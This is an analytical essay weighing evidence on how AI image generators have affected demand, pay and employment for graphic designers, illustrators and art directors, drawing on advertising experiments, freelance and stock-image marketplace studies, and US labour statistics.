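Only one generator, ArtArk, scored higher than the award winners overall, and only by about one point in a hundred. That result is suspect because an account called ArtArk-AI hosts the benchmark's code. The other results are only as reliable as the AI judge, which gave the award-winning swimming poster 67 out of 100 and ArtArk's version 82.5. A jury may admire an experimental poster for the same disorder that the AI judge marked down. AI judges also don't agree especially well with one another. In *Design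 Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), a test of AI design systems on 228 tasks, two AI judges' scores for the same work had correlations of between 0.37 and 0.60.

Software is also starting to choose among versions. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, the marketing researchers Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura connected a generator to two programs that predict which pictures will attract clicks and which will suit the brand. The predictions improve as results come in from real advertisements. Such a system needs thousands of viewers and a measurable goal, so it can work for an advertiser on Instagram but probably not for a ninety-seat theatre.

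Software can therefore do some of the instructing and choosing, and the 2026 generators also plan compositions. An art director still has to decide what the picture is for. A chatbot may be able to report that Chekhov called *The Cherry Orchard* a comedy, but somebody has to tell it that this production is playing it for laughs. The award briefs suggest that original ideas also still come from art directors, although an AI judge is a shaky authority on originality. These are the harder parts of the job, so they should help professionals' pay if clients keep paying for them. But a manager who already knows what the play is about can explain it to the generator in one sentence, and may not miss having an original idea.

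### Whether audiences notice

The third premise depends on somebody noticing the difference. The largest test used advertisements on Taboola, a company that places them on news sites. In the summer of 2023, Taboola gave its advertisers a free image generator built on Stable Diffusion 2. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,633 advertisements from 1,186 cases where an advertiser had launched both generated and uploaded pictures for the same campaign on the same day. People clicked on the two kinds about equally often.

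The researchers then asked online workers whether each picture looked human-made or AI-generated. The workers rated a quarter of the human-made pictures as AI-generated and failed to identify 59 per cent of the generated ones. Pictures that looked AI-generated attracted fewer clicks, but generated pictures that passed for human-made attracted more clicks than the human-made ones. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from the generator than large ones did.

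Those small advertisers are the closest match in these studies to the theatre's manager, and their results count against the third premise. People were put off by pictures that looked artificial, which is a different fault from weak design and one that newer generators have largely fixed. However, the "human-made" pictures were whatever the advertisers had uploaded, and designers may not have made them, so the generated pictures may only have matched ordinary online ads.

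Other researchers used professionals as the benchmark. Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, made 10,320 pictures with seven generators. According to TUM School of Management's *The Power of Generative AI in Visual Marketing* (2024), people rated the generated pictures higher than human-made ones for quality and realism. The researchers also gave the same briefs to generators and to freelancers. One of the generators cost $0.04 a picture, and a freelancer cost $100. In a live test, one generated banner drew 50 per cent more clicks than a professional stock photograph. That test compared one picture with another, and Exner and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, warn that the result of such a comparison depends on which pair the researcher picks.

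Daviet and Nishimura tested whole sets of pictures on Instagram for a company that sells outdoor activities. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that 0.98 per cent of people clicked on advertisements from the researchers' system, compared with 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's. Pictures from a generator tuned only to look attractive got 0.78 per cent, so the system's searching and testing raised the click rate beyond what attractiveness alone achieved. Eighteen months later, the system's pictures still led the company's current human-designed campaign, but only by 3.38 per cent to 3.24 per cent.

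In research described in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, advertisements that AI generated from scratch also got up to 19 per cent more clicks than experts' work. Using AI to modify the experts' own designs made no clear difference. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared advertisements made by people working with an AI partner with those made by people working with each other. In a field test on the social network X, where users saw the advertisements 4.9 million times, there was no overall difference in how the two sets performed.

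In the NYU Stern research, telling people that an advertisement came from AI cut clicks by 31.5 per cent. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports a similar dislike of AI when people chose directly between advertisements. AI's share of the votes was 21 percentage points lower among people who recognised its work, though it still won 59 per cent of the votes overall. Professionals could build a business on this dislike by guaranteeing that a person made the picture, which some illustration clients already ask for. But that guarantee concerns the picture's origin, so someone with no training could offer it too.

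None of these audience tests compared an untrained person's generated picture with a trained person's. Marketers checked the Instagram pictures against the company's standards, and specialists built the system that chose them. The tests also mostly counted clicks, which show that a picture caught someone's eye but are weak evidence that they remembered the theatre's name or would trust it enough to buy a ticket. For campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no clear difference in purchases between generated and uploaded pictures.

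The client decides whether to hire a designer, usually before any audience has seen the picture. An experiment could test the third premise. Small-business owners would each make a poster with a current generator, see it beside a designer's version for the same brief, and say what they would pay for the designer's. Some would see both posters immediately, and others would first keep their own on the wall for a month, which is closer to a theatre manager's situation.

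## What freelance and image marketplaces recorded

Online marketplaces keep records of what clients and sellers do. Freelance sites store every job a client posts. Stock-image libraries, which license ready-made pictures, store uploads and sales, and art-sharing sites store every picture and how many people saved it. Economists have used these records to estimate whether generated images flooded the market, whether quality fell, whether buyers bought more pictures in total, and whether established sellers gained or lost. Most of the data end in 2023, so the estimates apply to generators that still struggled with lettering and small corrections.

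### Comparing exposed work with unexposed work

A freelance site can lose clients for many reasons besides image generators, so counting illustration jobs before and after the generators arrived is not enough to measure their effect. Most of these studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in work that generators can do with the change, over the same months, in work that they can't. The figures below are made up.

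| Jobs posted per week | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster illustration | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| Audio editing | 100 | 90 | −10% |

Image generators don't edit sound, so something else, perhaps a weak economy, must explain the 10 per cent fall in audio editing jobs. If illustration jobs had also fallen by 10 per cent, clients would have posted 180 a week. They posted 150, so the estimated effect of the generators is a fall of 17 per cent, rather than the full 25 per cent.

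The calculation assumes that without the generators both kinds of work would have changed by the same proportion. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two moved together before the generators appeared. The estimate is also wrong if the generators affect the comparison work. If clients used the money they saved on posters to buy audio editing, demand for audio editing would rise and the harm to illustrators would look larger than it was.

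Researchers usually calculate with natural logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. In the example, the logarithm of 150/180 is −0.18, close to the true fall of 17 per cent. For large changes, the logarithm differs more from the percentage change. A result of −0.64 means a fall of 47 per cent, and 1.21 means a rise of 235 per cent.

### Fewer commissions on freelance sites

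Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.2 million jobs posted between July 2021 and July 2023 on a large, unnamed international freelance site. They compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio and video work, before and after 20 July 2022, when the first of the three best-known image generators opened to the public. The two groups had followed similar trends in the preceding year. Afterwards, relative to the comparison work, posts for graphic design fell by 18.5 per cent and posts for 3D modelling by 15.6 per cent. When the researchers used only data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the combined fall for design and modelling was about 13 per cent, so ChatGPT can't account for most of it.

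This counts against the fourth premise of the hopeful argument, that cheaper pictures increase demand for professionals, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Graphic design's share of the posts in the sample rose from 22.15 per cent before the generators to 24.29 per cent after, while the combined share of the three comparison categories rose from 12.18 to 13.51 per cent. Measured by total posts, graphic design therefore lost only about 1 per cent relative to them. The main estimate, 18.5 per cent, is much larger partly because it gives all 61 countries equal weight, however few jobs their clients post. A second model, better suited to counts that are often zero, gives a fall of about 12 per cent. Clients in the typical country probably did post fewer design jobs than they would have without the generators, but the site's designers as a group may have lost much less than 18.5 per cent of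 their work.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers' work histories instead of job posts. Their data covered about 81,000 people on Upwork, one of the largest freelance sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, people who offered design, image editing and art started 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less exposed occupations, and earned 5.2 per cent less. The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was roughly $10 a month.

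The fall in jobs was probably bigger than 2.1 per cent. Most freelancers start no job in most months, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a substitute whose results don't match percentages when so many values are zero. For writers after ChatGPT, it gave a 2 per cent fall in jobs, although a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth. The researchers also collected the profiles in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed an account. However, they had only a few months of data from before DALL-E 2, which is little time to establish that the two groups were following the same trend.

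*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), another study of a freelance market, found no clear change in image-related jobs after the first public generators, and suggests that the tools were not yet general or powerful enough to matter across many kinds of work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya, treats such conflicting results as a sign that these effects are hard to measure in detail. Researchers differ in how they group jobs and which work they use for comparison, and either choice can shift an estimate by several percentage points. Even so, none of these studies found the increase in commissions that the hopeful argument predicts.

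### Whether good ratings protected freelancers

The third premise is that buyers notice weak work and will pay for trained judgement. If so, the best freelancers should have lost least. Hui and colleagues tested this with six measures: a freelancer's number of past jobs, past earnings on the site, the skill level past clients had asked for, success rate, hourly rate, and whether Upwork had awarded a "Top Rated" badge. None was clearly linked to smaller losses. Image freelancers who had earned more before the generators came out lost more jobs and more income afterwards.

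Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by the same researchers, says the losses were especially pronounced among experienced freelancers. The paper itself calls the evidence for this only suggestive, because several of the differences were too small to separate from chance. It is safer to conclude that a good record did not protect freelancers than that it made their losses worse.

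One likely reason is price. The better freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices much after the generators arrived, so a client who was content with a generated picture saved the most by dropping them. The measures also reveal little about art direction. A freelancer can earn a "Top Rated" badge by cutting out backgrounds accurately and on time, which software now does. Someone with a rare gift for deciding what a picture should show would get the same badge, and the researchers could not tell the two apart.

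Pay may have improved for the work that remained, but the evidence comes from writing and coding jobs. Among employers who posted such jobs both before and after ChatGPT, Demirci and colleagues found that maximum budgets rose by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison jobs. The number of freelancers bidding for each job also rose, by 8.6 per cent, so freelancers faced more competition for the slightly better-paid work.

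### A commission site where orders rose

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from China. In October 2022 hackers stole an image generator that specialised in anime characters from NovelAI, an American company, and published it. Before that, few people in China could use such tools, because foreign services were hard to reach and no local company offered one. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used the leak as a natural experiment, comparing orders for full-body anime characters, which the leaked program drew well, with orders for wallpapers, which it did not. They collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 from Mihuashi, a site where clients commission artists.

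They report that the average price of a character fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue rose by 56 per cent. These figures are logarithms that the researchers read as percentages. Converted correctly, prices fell by 47 per cent, orders rose by 235 per cent and revenue rose by 76 per cent. If the whole change came from clients responding to lower prices, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.9, well above the 1 that the fourth premise requires. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 per cent of the orders that followed it, so little of the extra work went to new artists.

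There are good reasons to doubt a figure of 1.9. The "price" is the lower end of the budget a client posted, not what an artist received, and many posted orders were never completed. Revenue from completed orders also roughly doubled, but the average price can fall simply because many people with small budgets arrive, even if no artist charges less for the same drawing. Personal orders, for pictures the client may not use commercially, rose about nineteenfold, and a rise that steep in one kind of order could also come from a promotion or a popular new game. Zhang and colleagues had only one exposed category and one comparison category, so they could not rule out a separate cause that affected characters alone. Their tiny margins of error do not solve this problem.

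Commercial orders, which would include the theatre's poster, changed much less. Prices fell by about 9 per cent, while orders rose by 48 per cent and revenue by 34 per cent. This is the one result in this literature that resembles what the optimists expect. But the higher revenue may not mean better pay, because the data do not show how long the artists worked on each order. Nor do they show whether the artists used the leaked program. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients still needed artists because commissions involve rounds of small changes, which the program could not make on its own. Generators can now make many of these changes.

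### Generated pictures in a stock library

A stock library gives a cleaner test of whether buyers accept generated pictures, because human-made and generated images appear side by side at the same price. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the seller receives a third of the price. In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept generated images if sellers labelled them, but it excluded generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare search terms such as "tennis ball", where generated pictures could appear, with brand names such as Starbucks, where they could not. Their data cover 1,841 search terms, 62,000 sellers and 3.3 million images.

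The newest estimates appear in the abstract of a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026, posted on the Ryan Institute on Complexity's page *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). Each estimate is a change relative to the brand-name markets.

| Outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality score | +10% | +2% |

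The first row confirms the first premise, that generators let people produce finished-looking pictures in quantity. Combining the rows gives a rough estimate of the new market. For every 100 new images sellers would otherwise have uploaded, they uploaded 236, of which about 150 involved AI. For every 100 images buyers would otherwise have bought, they bought 182, of which about 110 involved AI. Generated images therefore made up a little under two-thirds of the new supply and about three-fifths of sales.

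The market grew, but sales of non-AI images fell by 28 per cent. The number of artists making them fell by 29 per cent, so sales per remaining artist held roughly steady. Goldberg thinks the weaker sellers left, telling Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." If so, the skilled artists who stayed avoided the loss, but their sales did not grow with the market.

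The quality score does not refute the second premise, that most amateur work is poor. Goldberg and Lam trained a program on images from before the change to predict from an image's content whether it would sell. An image therefore scores well if it resembles what buyers used to choose, which favors conventional images. The library also rejects low-quality and repetitive submissions, so its staff do some of the curation that an amateur might skip. And the label records whether a seller used AI but not whether the seller had any training, so an experienced photographer who generates a background gets the same label as a teenager who generates everything.

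The estimates changed considerably between drafts. In May 2025 the researchers put the rise in sales at 39 per cent, less than half the later figure, and the rise in active artists at 88 per cent, almost twice the later one. They also stressed in 2025 that generated images made the market more varied, whereas their 2026 abstract describes the images as clustered in a narrow range, which may limit their value. In every version, total sales rose and non-AI sellers lost ground, so those findings are the most reliable.

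The brand-name markets were very different from the markets they were compared with. Before the change, 82 per cent of new images in the brand-name markets found a buyer in a typical month, compared with 24 per cent elsewhere. Also, if artists who gave up on tennis balls started photographing coffee shops instead, the comparison group would grow and the losses elsewhere would look too large. The researchers tried a different way of matching the markets to address this and got largely the same results.

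Legal rules seem to have protected some artists. A seller who offers a picture of a recognisable person needs that person's written permission, which is hard to get for a face that a program invented. In the 2025 estimates, non-AI uploads fell by about 17 per cent in markets made up mainly of pictures of people and by about 23 per cent in the others. Generated images gained most in small, specialised markets, and took over almost completely in some. Few photographers had taken pictures for these searches, although buyers who want something unusual might be expected to need a professional most.

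The library's prices were fixed, so none of these results measure how demand responds to price. Buyers took more images because there were more to choose from and, by the researchers' measure, better ones.

### Newcomers and attention on art-sharing sites

Pixiv, a Japanese site with more than 100 million registered users, is the largest platform for sharing anime- and manga-style art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, collected every post around the launch of NovelAI's generator on 3 October 2022. By November, 22 per cent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of new comics. A comic character has to keep the same face and clothes from panel to panel, which the generator could not do, so the researchers used comic artists as the comparison group.

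Illustrators who joined Pixiv after the launch posted about nine-tenths of all the generated content. Those who relied mainly on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators uploaded between one and two. Fewer than 1 in 200 established illustrators switched to posting mostly generated work. The newcomers were probably mostly amateurs, though Pixiv's data show when people joined, not whether they can draw.

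Established illustrators responded by posting 10.1 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Those who used the site to sell subscriptions or books posted 14.3 per cent less, and the most prolific 1 per cent posted about 15 per cent less. The less active half posted about 7 per cent more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches that they finished by hand. The most prolific illustrators are not necessarily the most skilled, so these figures don't test whether training protected anyone. But the people with a living to make from their pictures cut back most. Earlier studies of popular artists and selected photographers had found declines of 21 to 38 per cent, which Kim and colleagues think exaggerate the effect on artists in general.

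The likeliest reason is that illustrators lost attention, which Pixiv's artists depend on to sell subscriptions and win commissions. After the launch, the average illustration collected about 30 per cent fewer bookmarks a month relative to comics. Illustrators of characters from the games and series that attracted the most generated pictures lost the most bookmarks, which suggests that the new pictures drew viewers away from their work. The only direct comparison covers established members, whose recent generated illustrations each collected an average of 63 bookmarks a month, against 75 for illustrations made without AI.

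Something similar happened to books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that AI-written books took revenue and top rankings through volume, not by competing on quality. On Pixiv, a mass of poor work seems to have made good work harder to find, contrary to the hopeful argument that it would make good work stand out.

Artists adapted by moving away from crowded kinds of work. The illustrators whose subjects were most exposed used fewer of the descriptive tags common in generated pictures and drew characters from a wider range of series. Goldberg and Lam likewise found sellers of non-AI images moving into niches. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises work by Yiu and colleagues, who found that freelancers also adapted, bidding on fewer jobs and changing the mix of jobs they applied for. Specialising may be a good strategy for one artist, but it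 means giving up ordinary work that used to provide a living.

Mihuashi's results contrast with Pixiv's even though the same program reached both sites in the same week. One difference is that Pixiv visitors browse for free and can save a generated picture instead of a drawn one, while Mihuashi clients pay someone to get a particular character right, perhaps one that nobody else has ever drawn. That suggests artists do better where clients, like art directors, care about specific details. But the Mihuashi comparison is poorly designed, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

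In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee analysed more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site to study artists who took up the tools. According to Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024), a note from Lee's research centre, artists who adopted a generator doubled their output in the first month and then settled at about 25 per cent above their old level. Other users' ratings of their work rose over time, by up to 50 per cent. However, these artists chose to adopt the tools, and people about to put more effort into their art may be the most likely to try something new.

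The most original subjects that adopters produced became more original over time, but their average subject became less original. In a follow-up, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu compared adopters with similar artists who did not use AI. They found that a small group of adopters contributed more new ideas, mainly because they made so many more pictures. The share of pictures containing a new idea fell. A client who wanted something new would have to look through more ordinary pictures to find it, which is an argument for paying a person to choose.

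Quoted in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence and the emergence of generative synesthesia*, Zhou supported the second premise by calling people's existing creative talents "key indicators of success with the technology". This matches the modest advantage that trained artists showed in the experiments. But viewers rate images on an art-sharing site for free, so their ratings don't show that anyone paid for the talent.

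### Commissions that leave the site

Freelance sites deal mostly in small jobs, which clients can most easily do themselves, so they are a good place to detect early losses. Work by Teutloff and colleagues, also summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, found that among jobs generative AI could replace, such as writing and translation, demand fell most sharply for short ones. Freelance sites are a poor guide to the profession as a whole, because large projects such as a national railway's visual identity rarely start as a post on Upwork.

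Suppose the theatre stops posting a £50 job for each new poster. The manager may be making the posters with a generator, a local studio may have taken over all the theatre's publicity, or last year's freelancer may now work for the theatre directly. Each leaves the site with one job fewer, but for the profession the first is a loss, the second could be a gain, and the third makes no difference. Hui and colleagues cite research suggesting that clients don't often replace online hiring with offline hiring, which makes the second less likely. The economist Stephany (2026) thinks the first is common, and describes in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* how people who once hired a freelancer for a logo now make one with AI. This is a plausible reading of the falling job counts, but not a separate measurement of where the clients went.

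The generators have also changed since these records were made. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI tools, and seven said that AI was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old designer and video editor, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now takes AI 15 minutes at most. Eleven interviews are too few to measure how much demand has changed, but they make it unlikely that the losses of 2022 and 2023 were only temporary.

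Freelance records offer evidence on the claim that bad amateur pictures send clients back to professionals. Demirci and colleagues' count of graphic design posts includes any jobs that clients posted on the site to repair or replace their own attempts, as when a café owner hires someone to fix a generated menu. In the first year of the public generators, there were too few of these jobs to stop design posts from falling relative to posts for other work.

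## Design employment since 2022

Freelance sites cover only part of the design trade. About 23 per cent of American graphic designers work for themselves, according to the careers site My Future. The rest work for employers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys to estimate how many people hold each job and what it pays. News reports often print these counts of past employment beside ten-year projections and surveys of employers' hiring plans, which are about the future.

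### Art directors, graphic designers and illustrators

American employers had 214,260 graphic designers in May 2024, slightly fewer than the 215,930 they had in May 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) put the number at 197,830 in May 2025, a fall of 7.7 per cent in a year. Graphic designers' share of American employees fell from 1.47 per thousand in 2019 to 1.27 per thousand in 2025.

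A list in Gizmodo includes graphic designers among 18 occupations that the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in the group fell 0.2 per cent over the year while total employment rose 0.8 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026). Customer service representatives got most of the attention because they lost 130,180 jobs, but that was 4.8 per cent of the occupation, a smaller share than graphic designers lost.

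If the hopeful argument is right, people who direct pictures should do better than people who make them. The table compares art directors with three occupations that make more of the pictures themselves.

| Occupation | Employees, May 2024 | Employees, May 2025 | Change | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art directors | 50,370 | 53,070 | +5.4% | $111,040 | $114,850 |
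| Graphic designers | 214,260 | 197,830 | −7.7% | $61,300 | $62,960 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 21,280 | 19,970 | −6.2% | $99,800 | $102,030 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 10,000 | 11,220 | +12.2% | $60,560 | $55,490 |

Art directors held up better than graphic designers, but their number has not grown since the generators arrived. It rose by 43 per cent, from 38,110 in May 2017 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2017*) to 54,470 in May 2022. It then dipped and partly recovered, and in May 2025 it was 2.6 per cent below the 2022 figure, a difference small enough to be chance. Over the same three years the number of graphic designers fell by 6.6 per cent. The growth in art direction therefore came before the public had image generators, and employment since then does not support the fourth premise, that demand for trained judgement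 grows.

Illustrators should be the most exposed to image generators, but they are the hardest to count. The Bureau groups them with painters and sculptors, and so few of them have employers that the estimate fluctuates widely. The 12 per cent rise in the table and the 8 per cent fall in median pay are probably noise. Animators are a little easier to track. Their number has dropped by almost a third since 2019, though many of them work in film and television, which have had other troubles.

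### How solid the fall is

Sampling error, which was roughly 3,000 either way in the 2023 estimate, can't alone explain the loss of 16,430 graphic designers. But the Bureau's method makes such a sudden fall surprising. Each year's estimate pools six half-yearly panels of employers collected over three years, and the 2024 and 2025 estimates share four of those panels. If the panels counted equally, employers in the two new ones would have had to report about 23 per cent fewer graphic designers than employers in the two they replaced. The Bureau's actual calculation is more complicated, but either employers cut many design jobs within a couple of years, or part of the drop comes from which large employers happened to be in the new panels. The May 2026 estimates, due in 2027, will replace two more panels and should help show which.

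Some designers may also have changed job titles. A few will have become art directors, but the number of art directors rose by only 2,700, which could account for at most a sixth of the fall. A designer who moves from brochures to apps leaves the category, because the Bureau counts web and digital interface designers separately. There were 113,330 of them in May 2025, with median pay of $104,000. Changes of category also distort the historical figures for typesetters, who were reclassified as they changed tools.

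The number of self-employed designers seems to have fallen between 2022 and 2024 while payrolls still looked steady, which is evidence against a shift from salaried work into freelancing. The Bureau's projections programme, which includes the self-employed, counted 270,900 graphic designers in 2022, a figure that appears in O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*, and 265,900 in 2024. Subtracting those on payrolls leaves about 59,000 in 2022 and under 52,000 in 2024. These estimates are rough because the payroll and projections programmes use different definitions, but the decline fits the fall in commissions on freelance sites.

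Employment grew in some other design occupations. Between May 2024 and May 2025 the number of interior designers rose by 2.8 per cent and the number of commercial and industrial designers, who work on manufactured products, by 10.7 per cent. Employment fell in occupations that work with text and moving pictures, by 18 per cent for technical writers, 11 per cent for film and video editors and 4 per cent for editors. The number of photographers rose by 1 per cent, though one might expect them to lose jobs along with graphic designers. Some of these are small occupations with noisy estimates, and the pattern has exceptions, but it looks more like the effect of generative AI than of a general cut in design spending.

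### What the jobs pay

The median graphic designer on a payroll earned $57,990 in May 2022 and $62,960 in May 2025, an increase of 8.6 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Median pay for art directors rose only slightly faster, by 9.2 per cent, from $105,180 to $114,850. American consumer prices rose by about 10 per cent over the same period, so pay in both jobs lost a little purchasing power.

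Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), a compilation of the Bureau's figures, shows that median pay after inflation fell between 2015 and 2025 by 1.2 per cent for graphic designers, 5.8 per cent for art directors and 12.1 per cent for fine artists. It rose by 17.8 per cent for web and digital interface designers. Art directors' pay began to fall behind inflation in 2016, years before image generators could have been the cause.

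The gap between the best-paid and the typical art director narrowed between 2022 and 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pay at the 90th percentile rose only 2.9 per cent, from $207,060 to $213,050, while pay at the 10th percentile rose 12 per cent. These figures cover only employees, who are a minority of art directors. In 2025 there were 53,070 art directors on payrolls, compared with 140,200 in the broader count.

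Graphic designers' steady pay may also make the trade look healthier than it is. In May 2023, printing firms employed 16,420 graphic designers at an average of $46,290, compared with $64,700 for all graphic designers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When a printer closes its design department, the median pay of the remaining designers rises even if none of them earns more.

### Projections and employers' expectations

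The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its outlook for graphic designers. It projected employment growth of 3 per cent from 2022 to 2032, then 2 per cent from 2024 to 2034. It now projects a fall of 1.7 per cent from 2025 to 2035, according to WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes the official figures. Between the last two rounds, the projection for fine artists fell from −1.2 to −2.9 per cent, while the projection for art directors stayed at +4.2 per cent, slightly above the 3.5 per cent projected for all jobs. The Bureau therefore also expects jobs directing visual work to hold up better than jobs making it.

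The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections extend historical relationships and assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, which may not hold for design. *Employment Projections* (2026) calls the result a scenario, not a forecast, and warns that the method is unlikely to work if technology moves much faster. The projections do allow for AI, and the report mentions that generative software may limit demand for some arts and design jobs. However, the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* adds that it makes such adjustments conservatively, only where the evidence is convincing. The projected loss of 1.7 per cent over ten years looks cautious, given that it was made soon after a measured loss of 7.7 per cent in one year.

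For its 2025 *Future of Jobs* report, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,000 employers with 14 million workers in 55 countries. Creative Boom's *It's official* reports that their answers put graphic design eleventh among the jobs expected to decline fastest over the next five years. The previous edition had forecast moderate growth. User interface and user experience design, which is planning how an app or website works for its users, ranked eighth among the fastest-growing jobs. The employers rated AI's ability to think creatively as low or very low but had more confidence in it for design tasks, which is close to the hopeful argument's distinction between judgement and production.

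This kind of ranking measures employers' opinions, not the number of jobs they expect to disappear, and an employer who has read a lot about AI may predict cuts that never come. The American count for May 2025 did move in the direction these employers expected. British employers seem more optimistic. A study by the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre (Creative PEC) and Work Advance, published in May 2026, found that nearly half of creative employers wanted to expand their workforce. Creative PEC's *Watershed moment for the Creative industries* (2026) lists app design, 3D modelling and user experience design among the scarce skills. Employers who want to expand may not end up hiring, though, and the jobs they find hard to fill mostly don't involve making posters.

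### The 200,000 lost creative jobs

*Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised an analysis of the Bureau's figures by the data journalist Joseph Politano. He found that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year, and compared the losses to those of the 2001 and 2008 recessions.

Politano counted jobs by industry, not by occupation. His total covers design firms, film, sound recording, broadcasting and publishing, as well as museums and the performing arts, which grew. It includes a film studio's electricians and accountants but excludes a hospital's graphic designer. In 2023 only 24,500 of the country's 212,720 employed graphic designers worked for specialised design firms. The number of graphic designers on payrolls fell by about 14,000 between May 2022 and May 2025, whereas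 the job losses Politano counted were almost as large as the whole occupation.

The words "by AI" in the headline are Wilkins's interpretation. Politano's period begins with the release of ChatGPT, so the losses came afterwards, but the timing doesn't establish what caused them.

*Creative Disruption*, an April 2026 report from Otis College, a Los Angeles art school, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar data, that AI was not responsible for the job losses. California's creative economy lost about 114,000 of its 848,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025. Employment fell by 29.6 per cent in film, television and sound and by 33.8 per cent in traditional media. The conclusion rests partly on shift-share analysis, which divides a region's job losses into national, industry and regional parts.

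In a made-up example, a state with 1,000 creative jobs loses 200, or 20 per cent. Over the same years, total national employment grows by 2 per cent, while national creative employment falls by 8 per cent.

- The national part is what the state would have gained had its creative jobs grown like all American jobs, which is +20.
- The industry part is the gap between creative jobs and all jobs nationally, −10 per cent, or −100.
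- The regional part is the gap between this state's creative jobs and everyone else's, −12 per cent, or −120.

The three figures add up to −200. In California, Otis's researchers attributed about half of the loss to the industry and the other half, 57,000 jobs, to conditions in the state. Prices there are about 11 per cent above the national average and housing costs more than 50 per cent above, so employers have reason to put lower-paid jobs elsewhere.

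The method is good at detecting what is peculiar to California. It can't rule out AI as a cause, because if AI destroyed creative jobs evenly across the country, the losses would appear in the industry part, which Otis's researchers explain by restructuring. They also checked whether the sectors most exposed to AI did worse in California than elsewhere and found no such link, but that tests only whether AI hurt California more than other states.

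The researchers' better evidence is that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than jobs across the rest of the state's economy. But that quarter includes software developers, and a large, growing occupation can hide losses in a small one such as illustration. The researchers also cite low adoption, since only about a fifth of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. In their own table, however, the figure was 46 per cent in publishing and 43 per cent in film and sound recording, the kinds of industry with the largest job losses. These facts don't show that AI caused the losses, but they do make the claim that "AI isn't responsible" too strong.

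Exposure measures can also mislead about vacancies, because a single score combines jobs that AI may replace with jobs it may assist. Otis's researchers found that openings in highly exposed creative occupations have stayed two to three times as numerous as those in less exposed ones. Goldman Sachs economists, according to the Daily Herald, separated the two groups and found that vacancies had fallen below their pre-pandemic level for jobs AI may replace, and more gradually for jobs it may assist.

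### Reports that design jobs are growing

In late 2026 several articles reported the reverse. North (2026), in *AI Was Coming for Your Design Job*, wrote that British design employment grew by 15 per cent between 2020 and 2025, to 2.27 million, and that AI was therefore proving to be more of an intern than a replacement. The source is a *Guardian* article of 7 September 2026, in which design industry leaders told designers not to fear being replaced.

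The figure of 2.27 million is too large to be a count of graphic designers, since it would make them one in fifteen of Britain's roughly 34 million workers. It implies about 1.97 million in 2020, which matches the estimate that the Design Council, a British charity, made for what it calls the design economy. That estimate covers architecture, software, product design and crafts as well as graphics, and it includes people in other roles at design firms, such as office staff.

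Growth measured from 2020 starts in the pandemic and includes two years before the public had image generators, so it can't show what has happened since. The article's other statistic, that the design economy grew by 40 per cent between 2019 and 2023, seems to measure the value of output, which can rise without any new jobs.

Both sets of reports can be accurate, since Britain may have many more people designing software and buildings than in 2020 while the United States has fewer graphic designers than in 2024. The British growth figure is not evidence that clients are hiring designers to replace bad amateur pictures.

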